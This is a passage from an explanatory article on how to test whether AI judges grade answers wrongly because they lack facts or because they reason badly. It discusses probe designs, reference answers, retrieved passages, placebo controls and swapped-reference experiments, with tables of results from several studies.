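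The measurements also have weaknesses. The models recognised 73% to 97% of the flawless solutions but found the first wrong step in only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. If the problems they could solve came with more flawless solutions, that alone would produce much of the gap, as the share of right candidate answers did in Lin and colleagues' study. The models may also have been marked wrong for numbering the steps differently. The human annotators numbered them from 0, and in one case GPT-4 described exactly the mistake they had marked but gave a step number one higher. GPT-5 was scored as solving only 30.5% of the competition problems, barely more than GPT-4, which is implausibly low and suggests that the scoring rejected some right answers.

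Zhang, Fu and Jin describe two problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, though it correctly assessed a solution to each. They take this as a sign that assessing draws partly on abilities other than those used in solving. But both solutions were flawless, and GPT-4 accepted most solutions, so these cases are weak evidence.

### Hard questions are hard to grade

A judge might grade worse on the questions it answers wrong because those questions are harder in general, even if no missing fact affected its verdicts. They may be longer, use more ambiguous wording or attract more plausible wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy in solving a type of task correlated strongly with their accuracy in checking solutions to it. A probe could therefore have this problem even if it used only factual questions and compared right and wrong candidate answers separately.

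A single correction for difficulty may not be enough. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models that were better at solving medium-difficulty problems were also steadily better at checking solutions to them, but the relationship was irregular on easy and hard problems. A model could solve an easy problem and still miss a subtle error in another solution to it.

Experimenters can estimate a question's difficulty from how often other models answer it correctly. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) did this for mathematics problems. Even among the problems a model solved correctly, its answers tended to be less stable and its solutions longer on those that other models solved less often. The questions a judge "knows" can therefore vary in difficulty, so an experimenter should match them on difficulty with the questions it doesn't know before comparing the two groups.

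Using several judges on the same items is better still. If ten judges grade the same candidate answer and six of them can answer the question, the experimenter can compare those six with the other four. The question and the candidate answer are identical, so neither can explain a difference. Because some judges are better overall, the analysis also has to adjust for each judge's average:

chance of a right verdict = judge's average level + item's average level + *δ* × *G*

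Here *G* is again 1 if that judge answered that question correctly, and *δ* is the advantage associated with being able to answer it. The 11 judges in *Do Before You Judge* graded the same answers, so the results could support this analysis. But the analysis wouldn't show whether a judge failed a question because it lacked a fact or because it made a reasoning error.

### Recognising an answer and guessing one

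People often recognise a name that they couldn't have recalled. Similarly, an AI judge may fail to recall who wrote a book but accept the right author when it sees the name. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares producing and checking facts in language models to recall and recognition in human memory. The earlier results it collects are mixed. One study found no advantage for checking on a standard set of factual questions, and another found tasks on which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

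In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) show how much a test based on a model's produced answers can miss. They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score.

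For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it. An ordinary probe would have recorded the model as not knowing these facts.

The same models might not have graded those answers correctly, because the classifier had access to internal activity that a written verdict may not reflect. When Gekhman and colleagues instead used the probability that the model would call an answer true, they measured less knowledge. Scores based on internal activity showed 57% more knowledge than the best scores based on output probabilities for Gemma, but only 14% more for Llama.

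In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three models to check their own solutions to very hard problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. A model that approved all of its own steps would get the same score for checking as for solving, so the higher checking scores show only that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

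Guessing causes the opposite error, because a judge can pass the probe without knowing the fact. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest. If each question has ten options, it gets about 4 more right by luck, which is 6% of all its right answers. If the questions are yes-or-no, it gets about 20 more right, which is a quarter of them. A yes-or-no question such as "May a company treat a telephone lease as a plain expense?" is therefore a poor probe when asked on its own.

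### Building a better probe

A probe separates knowledge from reasoning better if it tests each fact with its own question. For the lease, an experimenter could ask:

| What the verdict requires | Probe question |
|---|---|
| The exemption | What choice does the leasing standard give a company that leases a low-value item? |
| Its scope | Name some items that the standard treats as low-value. |
| The method | How does a company using the exemption charge the payments over the lease? |
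| The dates | How many months of a lease starting on 1 April fall before the end of December? |

A judge that fails only the last question has trouble with the calculation, not with accounting knowledge. Each question needs a new conversation because the question about the method would reveal that the exemption exists. A judge that answers all four correctly may still not think of the exemption when it grades an answer that doesn't mention it.

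The benchmark by Calderon and colleagues is a good model for the rest of the design. Besides the questions in varied wordings and directions described earlier, it includes multiple-choice versions that test recognition. These matter because the models in that study could recognise the answers to reversed questions even when they couldn't produce them. Each model answers every question eight times and passes a question if more than half of its scorable answers are right. The order of the multiple-choice options changes between attempts, so a model gains nothing by always picking the same letter.

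Models also answer with thinking on and off. If a judge can answer only with thinking on, it has the fact or can work it out, but may be unable to use it when grading with a small thinking budget. The comparison with grading is therefore fair only if the judge has the same thinking budget in both. A judge that can think at length in the probe but must grade in one word will seem to err despite knowing the fact, when it may have had no chance to recall it.

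### Finding errors despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues used this kind of repeated probe to find errors that models made despite knowing the answer. They call these errors HK+, and they use HK− for errors on questions that a model never answered correctly. The same design could work for judges, with the candidate answer replacing the misleading prompt.

The probe consists of one answer built from the model's most probable words and five answers sampled with some randomness. Each prompt begins with three example questions and their answers. In one case, Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it said the Pacific when given a different prompt that told it to be factual and included only one example. A candidate answer of "Pacific Ocean" might mislead a judge in a similar way.

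To test an AI judge, an experimenter would ask it each question six times without a candidate answer and keep the questions it always or never gets right. The judge would then grade right and wrong candidate answers to those questions. If it gives a wrong verdict on a question it always got right, it erred despite knowing the answer. A wrong verdict on a question it never got right may come from missing knowledge, but the judge could also have accepted the answer for another reason, such as a confident tone. To find out, the experimenter would give the judge the relevant fact for questions in both groups. If the sorting works, this should correct many more errors on the questions it never got right.

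The sorting appears to be fairly stable. When Simhi and colleagues varied the number of samples, the randomness, the answer length and the examples, any two versions of the probe put 92% to 94% of questions in the same category on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when they removed the examples. The labels can still be wrong, because the researchers looked for an exact match with the expected answer and so counted a correct answer in different words as a failure. And because the answers were so short, the probe would label a fact as unknown if the model could recall it only with thinking.

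Only about 5% of the trivia questions fell between "always correct" and "never correct", so leaving them out removed little data. Harder grading tasks may have many more such questions. A judge with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will get all six attempts right only about 53% of the time. An experimenter who discards these in-between questions could lose much of the data and would learn nothing about facts that a judge recalls only some of the time.

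Each judge also needs its own probe. To measure how much two models' knowledge overlapped, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions both knew by the number at least one knew. The overlap was about 0.8 on one of the two question sets and 0.6 on the other. Among the questions both models knew, their errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36. A list of questions on which one judge errs despite its knowledge therefore does little to predict where another will.

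### Sorting errors on questions that need several facts

Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2026) of Kyoto University used single-fact questions to sort a model's wrong answers in *LLMにおけるハルシネーションの原因別検出手法の比較* (a comparison of methods for detecting hallucinations by cause). They started with HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require several facts, and used the language model GPT-5 mini to break each question into sub-questions. For example, to say where Barack Obama's wife went to university and where that university is, a model has to know who his wife is, that she went to Princeton, and where Princeton is. The researchers checked the sub-questions for the first 100 questions by hand.

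Llama 3.1 8B then answered each sub-question five times and passed if at least three answers were right. When it got the main question wrong, the researchers labelled the mistake a reasoning error if the model had passed every sub-question and a knowledge gap if it had failed any. Of the 2,000 questions they started with, 1,638 required several facts, and most of the model's mistakes on these were knowledge gaps.

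The rule is biased towards finding knowledge gaps. If a model lacks one fact and also reasons badly, the rule always labels its error a "knowledge gap", even if supplying the fact wouldn't correct the answer. A model can also fail a sub-question about a fact it knows. If it passes 90% of such sub-questions, it passes all three in a set of three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The rule would then label 27% of its pure reasoning errors as knowledge gaps, and the proportion grows with the number of sub-questions.

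Some of the reasoning errors are also doubtful. The paper reports a limit of 64 tokens per answer, so the model may have had all the facts but too little room to connect them. That would be a deliberation error, but confirming it would require raising the limit and checking whether the answer changed.

Nakamori and colleagues used the labels to compare five methods of detecting wrong answers. The methods generally detected reasoning errors better than knowledge gaps, so the two categories differ in some way, but not necessarily in what caused the errors. Wrong answers about obscure facts could be harder to detect for other reasons.

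The study tested a model that answers questions, not one that grades answers. An experimenter could apply the same rule to a judge by breaking the verdict into the facts it depends on, including any needed to spot the candidate's particular mistake. A judge might know enough to calculate $7,875 but not enough about balance-sheet accounting to see where the rival answer of about $8,000 comes from. The experimenter would also need to check the labels by supplying the facts and having the judge grade again, which Nakamori and colleagues did not do. If this corrected as many "reasoning errors" as "knowledge gaps", the rule would not be sorting the mistakes by cause.

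## Giving the judge the missing facts

A closed-book probe can show that a judge lacks a fact, but not that the gap caused a wrong verdict. To test whether it did, an experimenter adds the fact to the judge's prompt, keeps everything else the same, and compares the new verdicts with those from a rerun of the original prompt.

What researchers can learn from giving an AI judge missing facts depends on what they add. They have rarely added just a single fact. Most have added a retrieved passage or a reference answer, and a reference answer contains conclusions that the judge would otherwise have to reach by reasoning.

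### Four kinds of help

The possible additions differ in how much of the judge's work they do. For the lease question, they might look like this:

| Addition | Example | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Background passage | Several pages of the leasing standard, including the exemption for low-value items | Find the exemption, see that it applies, count the months, calculate the expense |
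| Needed fact | "A company may charge the payments for a low-value item, such as a telephone, evenly over the lease." | See that the rule applies, count the months, calculate the expense |
| Final answer | "$7,875" | Compare two numbers |
| Worked solution | "$21,000 over 24 months is $875 a month. Nine months fall in the year, so the expense is $7,875." | Compare two texts |

A judge given the final answer or the worked solution can reject the twelve-month answer of $10,500 without counting anything. If it is given the passage or the needed fact instead, it still has to do the counting, so only these two kinds of help can separate a knowledge error from a deliberation error.

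Giving the judge the missing fact can help more than giving it the final answer. The balance-sheet answer of about $8,000 is within 2% of the correct $7,875, so a judge that allows for rounding might still pass it. The rule about low-value items would show the judge that the whole method is wrong.

The amount of thinking can change even when the thinking budget is fixed, because the budget is only an upper limit. A judge that reads a rule may write several extra sentences about how it applies. Experimenters can check for this by recording how many tokens the judge uses with and without the rule.

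### Expert answers as references

The lease question comes from Krumdick and colleagues, who measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, arranged as 80 two-question conversations, and spent about an hour on each question and its answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators labelled each of the 1,200 answers three times. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

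Five of the six models also served as judges. They reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict of five runs. Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. The pairwise grading used 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The table gives the judges' agreement with the humans (Cohen's kappa) on these pairs, as reported in the paper's April 2026 revision. The left half covers questions the judge had answered correctly, and the right half covers the rest.

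| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

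On questions GPT-4o could not answer itself, a human reference raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83. The gain may not have come from supplying missing knowledge, because the references were worked solutions. The one for the lease question divides the $21,000 by two and takes nine twelfths of the result to get $7,875. It would help a judge that knew the rule but miscounted the months just as much as one that did not know the rule. Some of the questions, particularly those on mathematics and reasoning, also require very little knowledge.

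The references also contained the marking standard. The annotators had the same references and were instructed to grade "as if the reference is correct", failing any answer whose final result or intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. A judge that solved a problem correctly by another method could therefore disagree with the annotators until it saw the method they expected. This may partly explain why human references also helped on questions that the judges could answer.

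The two-question conversations would allow a cleaner test. The first lease question is about how the standard treats low-value items, and its reference contains the rule. The answer to the second is the expense. An experimenter could show the judge only the first reference while it grades answers to the second question. The judge would then have the rule but would still need to work out the months itself. The prompts that Krumdick and colleagues published for second questions include both references.

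Giving the judges their own answers also helped on questions they could answer. It raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 and Phi-4's from 0.67 to 0.88. As in the similar experiment by Lin and colleagues, the judges improved without any outside facts, which suggests that the corrected errors came from too little thinking.

Using the judges' own answers as references lowered kappa for four of the five judges on questions they could not answer. Over all questions in single grading, GPT-4o and Llama gained nothing in F1 from answering first, but both improved with a human reference. GPT-4o scored 0.77 without a reference, 0.77 with its own answer and 0.85 with a human one. Llama scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.91 in the same conditions.

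A judge's own answer could also help as a reference because the judge was one of the six models that wrote the answers being compared. In some pairs, the judge had written the right answer itself, and that answer probably matched its reference closely. The judge could then pick it without checking any reasoning.

### References that should not help

Adding a reference makes the prompt longer and changes the task from checking an answer to comparing two. Either change might affect verdicts regardless of what the reference contains. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with a placebo, a reference answer taken from an unrelated question. They also tried human references that they had edited to be wrong, and GPT-4o answers that humans had verified as correct. All these comparisons use questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and the figures combine the five judges.

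| Reference | Kappa, all these questions | Kappa, questions the judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, verified | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.10, so the unrelated references made no clear difference overall. These references may have made judgments worse on questions the judges couldn't answer. The gain from the human references must therefore come from their content. Verified answers from GPT-4o did nearly as well, so it mattered little whether a human wrote the reference.

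The wrong references sharply reduced agreement because they led judges to mark correct answers wrong. A judge that always followed them would have marked nearly every answer wrong and had a kappa near zero, so these judges must not always have done so. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee et al., 2026) found that scores become unreliable when a reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training.

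An unrelated reference controls for the form of the added text, but it can't show which part of a correct reference helped the judge. Finding that out would take separate trials with the rule alone, the final number alone and the full solution.

### How a final answer replaces thinking

If a reference answer removes the need to reason, the thinking budget should matter less when a judge has one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports this pattern. A powerful model turned each exam into a rubric containing the official answer and the points for each part. With the rubric, small judges on low effort gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose, judges disagreed more, and effort mattered again. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer.

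This is a problem for using reference answers to diagnose missing knowledge. If extra thinking helps only when the judge has no reference answer, supplying one probably corrects many verdicts that extra thinking would also have corrected.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models given the reference answer could accurately judge answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves. The reference may have supplied a missing fact, or comparing two answers may just be easier than producing one.

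Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first measured what each judge knew about the task it would grade. They then had it grade with and without a reference answer, and varied the reference's position in the prompt. In three languages, judges without a reference passed too many wrong answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels on some of the items showed that these changes were generally improvements.

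If nearly all the changes in the 85% setting were repairs, the judge must have been wrong about 85% of the time without the reference, which is much worse than tossing a coin. That could happen if most of the candidate answers were wrong and the judge passed almost all of them. It needn't have lacked knowledge to do so, because a judge may pass any answer it sees no reason to reject, and a conflicting reference gives it a reason. Varying the reference's position shows whether placement matters, but measuring how much the content matters would require putting an unrelated reference in the same place.

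References work less well when a question has many acceptable answers. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges given only references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, such as answers that are less specific or cover a different part of a long list. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all share the error.

Kumar and colleagues measured a similar effect in news summaries, where judges had to find the sentences that contained errors. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 with only the summary and 0.769 when it also had the news article. A human-written reference summary in place of the article didn't help (0.552). With both the article and the reference, the judge scored 0.618 and flagged 70% of the error-free sentences, compared with 31% with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated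 whatever the reference left out as unsupported. An experimenter who tried only the reference summary might have wrongly concluded that the judge didn't lack information.

### Passages that leave the reasoning to the judge

Kumar and colleagues also compared the effects of a passage and a reference answer on the same 500 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each right answer with an invented wrong one and supplies a passage of relevant knowledge. Their main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when it saw only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 when it also had the passage, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead of the passage. The passage produced about three quarters of the gain that the reference answer did. Because the judge still had to find the relevant information in the passage and apply it, this gain is better evidence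 of missing knowledge than a gain from a worked solution.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the judge failed 54% of the right answers without the passage and only 15% with it. But when the researchers removed the question and showed the judge only the candidate answer, it failed 20% and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.79, even though this change gave it no new facts. They suspect that the question had led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and fail answers that disagreed with it. The prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. The passage improved balanced accuracy by 0.21 over the prompt with only the question and answer, but by only 0.06 over the prompt with the answer alone.

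A source text should help most with errors that the answer alone can't reveal. To test this prediction, the researchers coded 49 categories of error from four datasets, before scoring, by how much of the evidence for the error lay outside the answer. The source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely within it. The correlation between the coding and the gain was 0.65.

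This pattern fits missing information, because a general boost from a longer prompt would help with both kinds of error. Some of the fall came from two sets of translations out of English, where showing the judge the original English text reduced the errors found by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues believe the original drew the judge's attention away from the language of the translation. Without these two sets, the correlation was 0.58.

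They came closest to supplying a single fact in an experiment on RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers based on source passages, in which humans marked the errors. The judge received only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. When it received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. The judge thus needed only a small part of the source, but the selection also helped partly by finding the right place in the text for it.

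Kumar and colleagues varied whether an AI judge received the question, the source and a list of grading criteria for 166 RAGTruth answers. The source accounted for the whole rise in the share of errors found, while the criteria removed the most false alarms. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and a broader prediction they had made in advance failed. Still, the finding suggests that experimenters should give the judge the criteria in every condition, so that any gain from adding a fact doesn't come from a clearer standard.

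### When the passage does not contain the fact

An added passage may have no effect because it lacks the needed information. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program calculated the right answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems produced 4,530 candidate answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three judges graded them with no help, with the passages that the answering system had retrieved, or with the right answer and a rule for how close a candidate had to be to it. The table gives the judges' kappa.

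| Judge | No help | Retrieved passages | Right answer and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

The passages made almost no difference to Claude, an Anthropic model. This doesn't mean that Claude already had the facts, because many questions asked for something like the median efficiency of a group of devices. That might depend on hundreds of papers, and the judge received at most eight passages. Even when the answer was in a single paper, the passages only reduced the share of wrong answers that Claude passed from 35% to 30%. A paper may report results for several devices, and a passage often doesn't show which one the question is about.

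The jump to 0.982 is hard to interpret in terms of missing facts. With the right answer, the judge didn't have to do a calculation over a database it couldn't see, and the rule supplied the marking standard. The two much smaller Qwen judges were still wrong on 12% and 15% of answers when they had both the right answer and the rule. Comparing a candidate answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem, but judges can still get it wrong.

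The Qwen results also show why experimenters need to check both how often a judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. With passages, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the trusted verdicts rose from 49% to 71%, but the judge also became stricter. The share of wrong answers it passed fell from 58% to 26%, and the share of right answers it failed rose from 22% to 45%. Because four fifths of the candidate answers were wrong, any change that made the judge stricter would have raised agreement. Its balanced accuracy rose only from about 0.60 to 0.65.

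Han and colleagues had the judges regrade 300 items and found that 97% to almost 100% of verdicts stayed the same, so random variation was small. They did not report a trial with irrelevant passages, which would have shown whether Qwen3-8B became stricter because of what the passages contained or because any passage made it look for faults.

One of the six systems answered by querying the database, and for its answers the judge was also given the queries and their results. Claude, as the judge, passed 46.6% of this system's wrong answers without this material and 26.0% with it. For example, it detected that some queries calculated an average when the question asked for a median. The queries let the judge check how the system reached its answer, so a judge can improve with them even if it lacked no facts about solar cells.

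Web search poses the same problem. In the experiments by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, it gave the judges both new text and another chance to consider the answer. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some judges the search results for a different question.

### What irrelevant passages do

Kumar and colleagues ran a placebo control on RAGTruth. They replaced an answer's source with another answer's source, similar in length and from the same type of task.

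| Source shown to the judge | Share of errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

Giving the judge the wrong source produced almost half the increase in errors found that the true source did. The wrong source couldn't have contained the missing information, but it led the judge to flag more of the text, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance. The two sources differed in their effect on false alarms, which rose with the wrong source and fell with the true one. A second model decided which flags matched a marked error, and its standard was fairly loose. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the judge found no more errors with the true source than without it.

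An experiment that measures only repairs can make a useless passage look helpful. Suppose a researcher collects wrong answers that a judge passed, adds a passage to each, and counts how many verdicts change to "incorrect". A passage with no useful facts would score well if it made the judge more likely to reject any answer. To check for this, the researcher can add the same kind of passage to right answers and count how many the judge now fails.

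A placebo passage may also lower accuracy, which makes it a poor baseline on its own. Kumar and colleagues had two models answer HaluEval questions themselves. Llama 3.1 8B got 31.6% right with no passage, 92.6% with the relevant one and 20.0% with an irrelevant one. The relevant passage therefore raised accuracy by 61 percentage points compared with no passage and by 73 points compared with the irrelevant one. Experimenters should report both comparisons, because the 73-point difference includes the drop caused by the irrelevant passage.

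Irrelevant text does less harm when the relevant text is also there. When the researchers put the true RAGTruth source among up to ten unrelated documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

### Isolating one fact

A test of a single fact needs several versions of the prompt. For the lease question, an experimenter could add one of the following:

| Added text | What it tests |
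|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the verdict changes by chance |
| An equally long rule about valuing unsold stock | Whether any accounting rule changes the verdict |
| "Consider which simplifications the leasing standard allows." | Whether a reminder is enough |
| The rule for low-value items | Whether the fact corrects the verdict |
| "$7,875" | Whether the judge can use a right answer when it has one |

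A rule from a different part of accounting is a safer placebo than another rule from the leasing standard. For example, a judge that reads about the standard's simplified treatment for leases of 12 months or less might remember the exemption for low-value items.

The reminder adds no accounting knowledge, because the question already includes the fact that the company uses every simplification the rules allow. If the reminder works as well as giving the judge the rule, the judge had the fact but did not use it.

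Suppose a judge corrects 20% of its wrong verdicts when rerun with nothing added, 22% with the unrelated rule, 35% with the reminder and 60% with the needed rule. The best estimate of how much the needed rule's content contributed is 25 percentage points, the difference between 60% and 35%. Of the other 35 points, about 20 come from chance, perhaps 2 from the presence of a rule, and 13 from reminding the judge of something it could already recall. The experimenter should therefore not report that missing knowledge caused 60% of the errors.

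The choice of fact can also reveal the verdict. If a researcher reads the balance-sheet answer, sees its flaw and then writes down the rule it breaks, the judge can use the rule to locate the flaw, or may infer that the answer is wrong just because someone mentioned the rule. To avoid this, the experimenter should choose the fact from the question alone, before reading any candidate answers, and supply it with right and wrong answers alike. A judge that has learned from the fact will then pass $7,875 more often and the balance-sheet answer less often, while one that has only taken the fact as a sign of error will pass both less often.

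## When the judge disregards supplied facts

A judge may still accept the wrong balance-sheet answer after an experimenter gives it the rule for low-value leases. It may not have used the rule it was given, so the repeated error doesn't show that it already knew the rule.

### How partial use shrinks the measured effect

Drug trials have the same problem. If half the patients who receive a drug never take it, the average benefit across the whole group is only about half the benefit to those who do. Hesser (2020), in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, gives the general formula, where *c* is the share of people who take the treatment:

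effect on everyone = *c* × effect on takers + (1 − *c*) × effect on non-takers

If the treatment does nothing for people who don't take it, the second term is zero. *Treatment compliance and effectiveness of a cognitive behavioural intervention* (Knox, Lall and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a trial of group therapy for back pain. Of the 468 patients assigned to therapy, 37% attended too few sessions to count as treated. Across everyone assigned to therapy, it had reduced pain after a year by 7.0 points more than advice alone, on a 100-point scale. Among those who attended enough sessions, the estimated benefit was 10.4 points.

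Suppose the lease rule raises an AI judge's probability of a right verdict from 0.10 to 0.85 when the judge uses it, and has no effect otherwise. If the judge uses the rule in 40% of runs, the measured effect is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If it uses the rule in 10% of runs, the effect is 0.075, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Dropping the cases in which the judge didn't use the fact could make the comparison unfair. Hesser warns that the equivalent step in a trial does this, because patients who follow a treatment differ from those who don't. In the back pain trial, the patients who followed the treatment were older and had less pain at the start. A judge might likewise use a rule mainly on items that are easy to grade.

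Experimenters can have the judge grade the same item with and without a supplied fact. They can use one set of runs to find the items on which the judge uses the fact, then compare the two conditions on those items in fresh runs, though the result applies only to those items.

### Swapping the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges use a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (Google searches), PopQA (questions about more and less famous people and things) and SciQ (science exam questions), and 452 from FreshQA (questions whose answers may change over time).

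The researchers replaced the reference answers with wrong ones in two main ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, such as a different person's name. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, it replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor. A plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as saying that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". The researchers kept only plausible swaps that none of their 13 judges believed.

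GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, which gave four pairings per question:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The last two verdicts look absurd, but the judge's task was to check the candidate answer against the reference, whatever the truth. The researchers averaged accuracy over the two pairings with each reference and took the difference:

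accuracy gap = accuracy with original reference − accuracy with swapped reference

A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by the true answers would get the first two pairings right and the last two wrong, for a gap of 100 percentage points.

The 13 judges were GPT, Llama and Qwen models. The table shows results for four of them on NQ-Open. The last two columns give the percentage of correct verdicts when the reference was a random swap.

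| Judge | Gap, random swap | Gap, plausible swap | Failed the original answer | Passed the matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 91.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 88.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 83.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 92.6 | 98.7 |

The last two columns suggest that Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4o failed any answer that either the reference or their own knowledge contradicted. This is more complicated than the researchers' conclusion that judges disregard a reference that conflicts with their knowledge. Qwen-3-30B failed the original answer 89% of the time. That answer was true, so the judge must usually have been using the reference. Yet it also failed about half of the answers that matched the reference, which means it failed both answers on at least 38% of the questions. GPT-4o failed both on at least 65%.

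The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B made the opposite mistake. It passed nearly every answer that matched the reference, but it also passed about 16% of the original answers, which contradicted the reference. Thinking may not explain the whole difference between the two Qwen judges, because they are separately released models rather than one model with thinking turned on or off.

Gaps after random swaps were largest on SciQ for most judges, reaching 49.3 points for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers suggest that models hold stable scientific facts especially firmly. Larger judges were not reliably better. On NQ-Open, the gap was 30.4 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 23.7 for the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. But GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, so not all AI judges have this problem.

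### Is belief the cause?

A judge might have a large gap because it follows the instruction to use the reference poorly. To test this, the researchers asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a swapped reference when it matched their own answer, which counts against poor instruction-following as the cause.

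This test has a weakness. On questions the judge got wrong, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief, so a judge that favoured its beliefs should have graded better with the swapped reference. But the judges did about equally well with both. They may have held these beliefs weakly, or their answers may have been close to the original references. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

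The researchers' results on fame are better evidence that a judge's beliefs matter. They replaced people's names in the references with names from either the 50 people in PopQA with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages or the 50 with the least-viewed. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge probably knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to reject him as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but may know nothing that rules out an obscure person.

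The evidence on changing facts is mixed. On FreshQA, the gaps were smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, perhaps because judges hold weaker beliefs about quickly changing facts. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text persuaded models least on changeable facts. The results may differ because those models were answering questions rather than grading answers.

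### Attempts to fix it with prompts

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows the accuracy gap in some of the settings.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 27.1 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 18.5 |
| Examples of grading with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 25.9 |
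| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 15.7 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 16.7 |

The direct instruction reduced the gap in every setting but left more than half of it. Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but increased it for random swaps on every dataset except PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap, and in all 50 the judge had overruled the reference with its own knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* example, the judge wrote in its rationale that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan. More reasoning can therefore make a judge less likely to use a supplied fact if the fact looks absurd.

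### From false references to missing facts

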